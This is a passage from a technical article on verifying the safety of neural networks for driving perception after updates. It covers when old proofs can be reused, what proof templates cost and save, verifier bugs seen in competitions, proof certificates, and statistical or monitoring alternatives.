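In the first row, certified training lowers accuracy by about 7 percentage points compared with adversarial training and raises the share of proved images from almost none to nearly two thirds. The adversarially trained network may still have been robust, since it withstood a strong set of attacks on 73% of images, but the verifier could seldom prove that no attack would succeed. With a larger permitted change, the accuracy loss rises to 23 points, which would be hard to justify in a car. The loss relative to an ordinary network is probably larger still, because adversarial training usually reduces accuracy too.

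Published results may also be a little optimistic. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, found that researchers commonly tune their methods on their test images, which inflates the scores. The paper also reports little progress at the larger permitted change since the earliest interval-based methods.

Kaulen and colleagues' results on verification time are more encouraging for frequent updates. Cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image reduced one method's total verification time from 1,585 to 227 hours without changing the best trade-offs between accuracy and proved robustness. They argue that certified training should aim for networks that are quick to verify, rather than for a few extra proofs from very long runs.

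A developer would have to continue certified training through every update, because ordinary fine-tuning does nothing to keep the intervals narrow. Krukowski, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025) do this in *SHIELD*. They reason that if the correct label's score is ahead by at least M, an update that moves every score by less than M/2 can't change the label. For a proof, that limit has to hold throughout the image's neighbourhood, but their condition measures the change only at the image itself. Their training also encourages small changes without enforcing a limit.

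### When the correction lies outside the region

Developers often update a driving network because it has made a serious mistake, and keeping the weights inside a safe region can prevent them from correcting that mistake. Suppose the waypoint network puts the waypoint at 0.70 in a newly collected image where the lane ends at 0.65. In the two-weight example, no permitted change moves the output by more than 0.02. If the new image's neuron values fall in the same ranges, the same limit applies, so training inside the region can lower the waypoint only to 0.68, which is still outside the lane. To fix the mistake, the developer has to leave the region and prove the old property again.

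If the current network already violates the property, no safe region exists around it. This can happen when engineers tighten a requirement after an incident. The algorithm by Anisimov and colleagues stops in such cases. They also note that even when a safe region exists, it may not contain any network that does the new task well.

New inputs still need their own proof, because a region computed for D_in guarantees nothing about the added inputs Δ_in. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues deliberately leave performance on new data out of their definition. Proofs about whole control systems have the same gap. In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that a previously unseen obstacle can invalidate a certificate after deployment. They keep the old certificate where nothing has changed and repair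 it around the obstacle, retraining only if that fails.

A perception developer could divide the work in a similar way. If the region guarantees the full safety property on D_in, the verifier only has to check Δ_in after training inside that region. This works only while the network keeps the same layers and the old requirement still applies, so it doesn't help with a new architecture and may not help with a new camera.

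Repeated updates leave less and less room to change the weights, because the weights must stay inside every earlier region. If the developer has stored the old data, they can compute a new region around the latest weights. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues did this with up to 15,000 stored examples and greatly improved accuracy on the harder digit tasks, but they had to certify the old data again.

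## When does reuse pay, and when must everything be proved again?

An attempt to reuse an old proof saves time only if it succeeds. If it fails, the developer has spent time on the attempt and still has to run the full proof. Let c be the cost of the attempt, F the cost of a full proof and p the chance that the attempt succeeds. On average, trying reuse first costs c + (1 − p)F, while going straight to the full proof costs F. Reuse is therefore cheaper when

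c + (1 − p)F < F, which simplifies to p > c/F.

In Cheng and Yan's model-car experiment, the fastest check took 0.16% of the original verification time (c/F = 0.0016), so it would save time on average if it succeeded more than once in 625 attempts. The slowest took 37.52%, so it would have to succeed about 38% of the time. That second figure includes only the slower of two checks that ran in parallel. On a single machine, the two could take up to 75.04% of the original time, and reuse would then have to succeed more than three times in four.

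All four weight updates in the experiment passed. But if the attempts were independent, a method that works only 47% of the time would still succeed four times in a row about once in twenty. The results therefore give some support for reuse when it takes 37.52% of the effort of a full proof, but not when it takes 75.04%.

Failed attempts can also take longer than successful ones, because a verifier may keep splitting cases until someone stops it. If a success costs c₁ and a failure costs c₂, the condition becomes

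p > c₂ / (F + c₂ − c₁).

Suppose a successful attempt at reuse takes 5% as long as a full proof. If the developer stops failing attempts after half the time of a full proof, reuse has to succeed in 34% of attempts to break even on time. If the limit is 10% of the time of a full proof, the required success rate falls to 10%, but the shorter limit will cut off some attempts that would have worked. The developer needs some limit because reuse on heavily pruned networks sometimes took many times as long as a fresh proof.

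The rule compares average running times, but a developer with a release date may care more about the worst case. In the earlier illustration, the full proof takes eleven days and the release cycle is two weeks. A check that takes 0.16% of the full proof's time finishes in 25 minutes, so its failure barely delays the full proof. A check that takes 37.52% runs for just over four days, and if it fails, the full proof ends on day 16 and misses the release. With a second set of machines, the developer can start the check and the full proof together and cancel the full proof if the check succeeds. A failed check then causes no delay, but the computing bill is higher.

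### Proof templates

Preparing for reuse also takes computation, and it reduces the total only if the developer uses the stored results often enough. A proof template, for example, is a box of values at one layer for which the verifier has already proved the property through all the remaining layers. For a new input region, the verifier computes bounds up to that layer. If they fit inside the template, the proof is finished; otherwise, the verifier continues through the remaining layers as usual.

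To build a template, the verifier first finds the largest neighbourhood of an image that it can prove. It then widens the bounds at the chosen layer step by step, for as long as the rest of the proof still holds, so that the template will cover more of the later regions.

Two groups developed the idea of reusing proofs in 2022, according to *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*. In their work on shared certificates, Fischer and colleagues reused templates across different input regions of the same network, which cut the computation needed for verification by a factor of up to 2.9. In their work on proof transfer, Ugare, Singh and Misailovic adapted templates from one network to approximate versions of it, such as quantized ones.

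*Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, published in August 2026, examines when templates save time. It considers a batch of r queries, each of which asks whether the label of one image can change when particular pixels vary. The total time is

t_gen + r × (t_pref + t_match + (1 − ρ) × t_tail).

Here t_gen is the one-off time to build the templates. For each query, t_pref is the time to compute bounds up to the template's layer, t_match the time to compare them with the templates, and t_tail the time for the remaining layers. The match rate ρ is the share of queries whose bounds fit inside a template. If every layer takes equally long, the speed-up over verification without templates is

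S = 1 / (1 + o − ρ(L − k)/L),

where L is the number of layers, k is the layer with the templates, and o is the time spent building and matching templates as a share of the baseline time.

In a network with seven layers, templates at layer two and an overhead of 0.12, a match saves five sevenths of the work. If 90% of queries match, the speed-up is 1 / (1.12 − 0.643), or about 2.1. If only 10% match, it is 1 / (1.12 − 0.071), or 0.95, so templates make verification about 5% slower. Templates break even at a match rate of 0.12 ÷ (5/7), or 16.8%. This is the same rule as before, except that a match saves only part of the work.

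Later layers usually have a higher match rate, but each match saves less time. In this example, the break-even match rate rises to 42% at layer five, and even a 100% match rate gives only a 1.2x speed-up.

### Why match rates differ

Unstable neurons largely explain why some networks have high match rates and others don't. If a query's bounds fit inside a template's, every neuron that is unstable in the query is also unstable in the template. A template that covers many queries therefore includes all of their unstable neurons.

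Suppose a layer has 200 neurons, and each of ten queries makes ten of them unstable. If the same ten are unstable every time, one template with ten unstable neurons can cover all the queries. If each query makes a different ten unstable, with no overlap, the template needs at least 100 unstable neurons, and its bounds will probably be too loose to prove anything. The jointly stable neurons, which stay stable in all the queries or in a chosen share of them, make up 95% of the layer in the first case and 50% in the second.

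*Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* measured proof sharing on twelve classifiers of digits or small photographs, each with seven layers of 200 neurons. The classifiers were trained with six methods, and each was measured on 100 images. In most networks, few first-layer neurons were jointly stable when stability was required in nearly all queries, and first-layer templates rarely matched. Joint stability and match rates were both higher in later layers. Networks with certified training usually had higher match rates than the others.

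Joint stability doesn't guarantee a match, though. Two of the photograph networks, one trained normally and one trained adversarially, had many jointly stable neurons in their early layers but few matches. A neuron that ranges from 1 to 2 in one query and from 5 to 6 in another is stable in both, but a template for both has to cover everything from 1 to 6. Joint stability is therefore more useful for ruling out reuse than for predicting that it will work.

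### Testing before committing

The same research produced FastCert, a tool that estimates the match rate before using templates for verification. For each image, it builds one, two or four templates at each candidate layer and tests them on 200 sample queries. It keeps the layers whose match rate is above break-even. If no layer qualifies, it verifies without templates.

FastCert's evaluation used 750,000 queries per network, drawn from ten images and generated by CoVerD, the few-pixel verifier described earlier, and its predecessor Calzone. With two ways of computing bounds, this gave 48 combinations of network, query generator and bounding method. In 46 of them, FastCert was faster than the earlier practice of putting one template at each of layers two and three. The average speedup was a factor of 1.13, which saved about seven hours in total.

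Results vary widely around that average. On one digit classifier, the fixed templates matched 0.5% of queries and made verification about 10% slower. FastCert chose other layers and template counts, matched 88.7% of queries and ran 1.17 times as fast as verification without templates. On another classifier, the fixed templates already matched 87%, and FastCert raised the speed-up only from 1.91 to 2.10 times. Where templates didn't help, the fixed approach slowed verification by 10.1% on average, compared with 1.6% for FastCert.

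Each of these queries concerned a single, unchanged network, so any conclusion about updates is an inference. A template depends only on the weights after its layer. If an update changes only earlier layers, the template is still valid, although the new bounds may no longer fit inside it. If an update changes later layers, the developer has to prove the template again, but this may take little computation relative to the number of queries, since four templates require only four partial proofs and may then be reused across 75,000 queries.

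The sampling step probably carries over more directly. A developer with an old branch-and-bound tree could pick 200 of its final cases at random, bound them with the new weights and see how many pass. If 190 pass, most of the old tree is still useful, but if only 20 pass, a fresh proof is likely to be faster. This check would take a few minutes and would be a better way to estimate whether reuse will save time than guessing from the size of the weight change.

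### Changes that call for a full proof

A new architecture usually leaves nothing to reuse, because the stored bounds and the old search tree refer to layers and neurons that no longer exist. If a redesign keeps the early layers, though, the new proof can start from the bounds at the last unchanged layer. With a new camera, those early bounds no longer hold, and templates at later layers can be reused only if the developer doesn't retrain those layers.

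A changed property does not always need a full new proof. If the safe output set grows, the old proof still holds. If the set shrinks, the developer can compare the new set with the stored output bounds. Suppose the waypoint proof put the output between 0.37 and 0.63. Narrowing the safe interval from 0.35–0.65 to 0.36–0.64 then requires no new work. Narrowing it to 0.38–0.62 does, but the verifier can keep every case in the old tree whose bounds fit within the new interval and split only the others. A requirement on a different output, such as the distance to the car ahead, needs its own proof, but the bounds on the inner layers remain valid.

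After extensive retraining, the old search tree may slow the verifier down, so the developer should first try a small sample of its cases.

Repeated small updates can use up the slack in an old proof. If the old waypoint proof has a slack of 0.02 and each update can shift the output by up to 0.006, three updates can use 0.018, and a fourth could exceed the limit. A full proof of the current network gives a new value for the slack. If comparing two versions takes 5% of the work of a full proof, three comparisons followed by one full proof take as much work as 1.15 full proofs, compared with four for proving every version from scratch. If the network itself has drifted close to the safety limit, a full proof won't help, and the developer has to retrain the network.

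Developers also have to start again if they didn't keep records of the earlier proof. A verifier's answer of "proved" does not include the layer bounds, the search tree or the slack. To reuse a proof, a developer has to save these along with the exact weights, input region, safe output set and verifier version. Saving them takes little time compared with an eleven-day proof.

### When the verifier was wrong

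A fault in the verifier could invalidate any proof it has produced, including proofs that reused its stored bounds. Reusing an old search tree is safer than reusing those bounds, because the corrected verifier recomputes the bounds for every case in the tree.

Verifiers do sometimes "prove" false properties. The 2025 verification competition included a test of 50 false properties, each with a counterexample that ordinary attacks were unlikely to find. Kaulen and colleagues report that NeuralSAT "proved" 12 of them and CORA 18. The α,β-CROWN team designed the test, and the verifier it entered found counterexamples to all 50.

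The organisers scored the contest in two ways because rounding can make a counterexample work on one machine and fail on another. The 30 wrong proofs earned points as correct answers when the scoring allowed no tolerance for rounding, but each incurred a 150-point penalty when the tolerance was one millionth. Some of the wrong answers may therefore involve counterexamples very close to the safety limit, but the test's designers consider any reported proof on these problems a likely sign of a bug.

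The 2026 competition used a new set of 60 problems. At least 14 of the properties appear to be true, since five verifiers each proved 14 without a penalty. Ladner and colleagues report that CORA had no penalties this time, NeuralSAT had eight and α,β-CROWN had one. Verifiers are also penalized for invalid counterexamples, so these nine penalties were not necessarily for false proofs.

Outside such tests, a false proof can go unnoticed. In 2026 the verifier ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties of two small vision transformers, while the next best verifier proved 123. Nobody produced a counterexample, so ACT received full credit. The extra proofs may well be right, because the benchmark's designers had already removed most properties that attacks could break, but the contest could not confirm them.

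A developer can reduce this risk by running a second verifier written by different people. More verifiers are becoming available. Vibecheck came second in the 2026 competition with no penalties, and its developers at Stony Brook University wrote it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Two separately written verifiers can still share a mistake, for example if both ignore rounding.

### Proofs that another program can check

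A proof certificate lets a developer trust a result without trusting the verifier that produced it. The verifier records its reasoning in enough detail that a much simpler program, the checker, can confirm each step without doing any searching.

The earlier branch-and-bound example shows what such a record could contain. The property was y ≥ −1.5, with x₁ at most 2 and x₂ at most 1. When both neurons are active, y = 13 − 4x₁ − 6x₂, and the certificate needs only two numbers, 4 and 6. The checker multiplies x₁ ≤ 2 by 4 and x₂ ≤ 1 by 6, then adds the results to get 4x₁ + 6x₂ ≤ 14, so y ≥ −1, which proves the case. This check takes only a few multiplications and additions, even if the verifier needed a long search to find the two numbers.

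For a complete proof, the checker confirms that every split covers both states of the neuron and that the numbers for each final case prove the property. It can use exact fractions to avoid its own rounding errors. Because the checker's code is short, people can inspect it closely or even verify it formally.

If someone finds a fault in the verifier, the developer reruns the checker on the stored certificates. Certificates that pass are valid despite the fault, so only those that fail need new proofs.

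Large proofs can produce large certificates. The quadrotor proof described earlier had 1.1 billion subproblems, which means about 550 million final cases. At one kilobyte per case, its certificate would take 550 gigabytes. A certificate also can't show that the input region includes the right images, or that the car's computer rounds numbers as assumed in the proof. Competition entrants don't yet have to supply certificates, but Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them as a long-term goal.

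### When a proof is out of reach

A developer may be unable to complete even the first proof for a full-size driving network, and must then rely on other evidence, which regulators already accept. None of this evidence covers every input, but most of it is much easier to renew after an update.

#### Proofs of small components

A developer can still prove properties of small parts of the system, such as a conventional program that brakes whenever the reported distance to an obstacle is less than the stopping distance plus a margin. The stopping distance is v²/2a, where v is the car's speed and a its deceleration. A proof could cover every speed and every reported distance. It would remain valid however often the developer retrained the perception network, because the braking program would not have changed.

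But such a proof assumes that the reported distance is right, which is the hard part to prove. A proof about only the last few layers of a network is similarly limited, because it assumes which values the earlier layers can produce.

#### Statistical guarantees

Conformal prediction adds safety margins to a network's outputs so that errors stay below a chosen average rate. It uses labelled images held out from training. The method doesn't examine the network's internals, so the network's size hardly matters.

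*Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to object detectors. The method sets three parameters: the confidence threshold below which the system ignores a box, the margin added around each remaining box, and the number of labels kept for each object. It sets the threshold first because the other two depend on which boxes remain.

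The basic calculation for one parameter is short. Let λ be the margin, and let Lᵢ(λ) be the loss on calibration image i, a number between 0 and B that cannot rise as the margin grows. For a target rate α, the method picks the smallest λ for which

(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra B allows for the worst possible result on the next image. The expected loss on that image is then at most α.

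Suppose the loss is 1 if a box fails to enclose a pedestrian completely and 0 otherwise. With 999 calibration images and a target of 1%, the sum of the losses plus 1 can be at most 10, so the developer widens the boxes until they fail on at most nine images. The target can't be below B/(n + 1), where B is the maximum loss and n is the number of calibration images. That limit is 0.1% here, and a target of one in a million would require 999,999 images.

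Like the guarantees of average accuracy described earlier, this one can hold even if the detector always fails on some group of images. It also averages over possible sets of calibration images, so an unlucky set can give a higher error rate than the guaranteed average.

Andéol and colleagues assume that the detector is fixed and that the calibration images and new images are independent draws from the same source. Consecutive video frames are not independent, so a developer should not count 999 frames from one drive as 999 independent images. Under these assumptions, the developer also has to recalibrate after retraining the network or entering a new city. Running the detector on 10,000 images at 20 images per second takes just over eight minutes. Collecting and labelling suitable images takes longer, and images used for fine-tuning can't also be used for calibration.

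Developers should keep probabilistic guarantees separate from proofs. NNV, a verifier with both exact and probabilistic methods, reported 190 of 200 properties of photograph classifiers as proved in the 2025 competition. Allowing a small tolerance for rounding, the organisers judged 19 of those answers wrong.

#### Regression tests

A regression test reruns a fixed set of scenarios on each new version to catch mistakes that an earlier version did not make. A pass is evidence only about those scenarios, unless they were a fresh random sample. If they were, 3,000 passes without a failure would give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. A regression suite rarely supports that claim, because engineers choose the scenarios deliberately and keep fixing the network until it passes them.

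Every update makes the old test results obsolete, but rerunning the tests takes about the same effort however much the weights changed. Regression tests are therefore a natural first step even when a proof is possible, because a network that fails a known scenario needs fixing before anyone starts an eleven-day attempt to prove it safe.

#### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor, like the one Cheng and colleagues required for the Audi network, raises an alarm when an image or its inner-layer values fall outside an expected region. If a proof covers exactly that region, it applies to every image that raises no alarm. Without a proof, the lack of an alarm shows only that the image resembles earlier ones by some measure.

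A monitor can't correct the network's output, so the car needs a safe response to an alarm, such as slowing down or relying on another sensor. False alarms also limit how strict the monitor can be. At 30 images per second, a false alarm on one image in 10,000 means one about every five and a half minutes.

As with the model car, the region must be recorded again if an update changes layers before the monitored point. If only later layers change, the monitor can stay the same, but the proof behind it must be redone.

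### Choosing by type of change

The table applies when the developer has kept the old proof's records. Without them, most of the options that take less work are unavailable. Each attempt at reuse should have a time limit based on the break-even rule.

| Change | Try first | Full proof needed |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller input region or larger safe output set | Nothing, because the old proof still holds | No |
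| Slightly larger region, same weights | Check the added inputs against the stored layer bounds | Only for the added inputs, if the check fails |
| Smaller safe output set, same weights and region | Compare it with the stored output bounds, then split the cases that fall short | Only if the records are missing |
| New weights in the last layers only | Start from the bounds at the last unchanged layer | If the remaining layers fail the check |
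| Small changes to all weights, including quantization | Bound a sample of the old cases, then reuse the layer bounds or search tree | If few sampled cases pass or the slack has run out |
| Heavy pruning or long retraining | Bound a sample of the old cases | Usually |
| New camera or architecture | Look for unchanged layers whose bounds or templates still apply | Almost always |
| Fault found in the verifier | Run an independent checker on the stored certificates | For every proof without a valid certificate |
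| Any update to a network too large to prove | Rerun the tests, recalibrate the margins and update the monitor | Not feasible, so prove small components instead |
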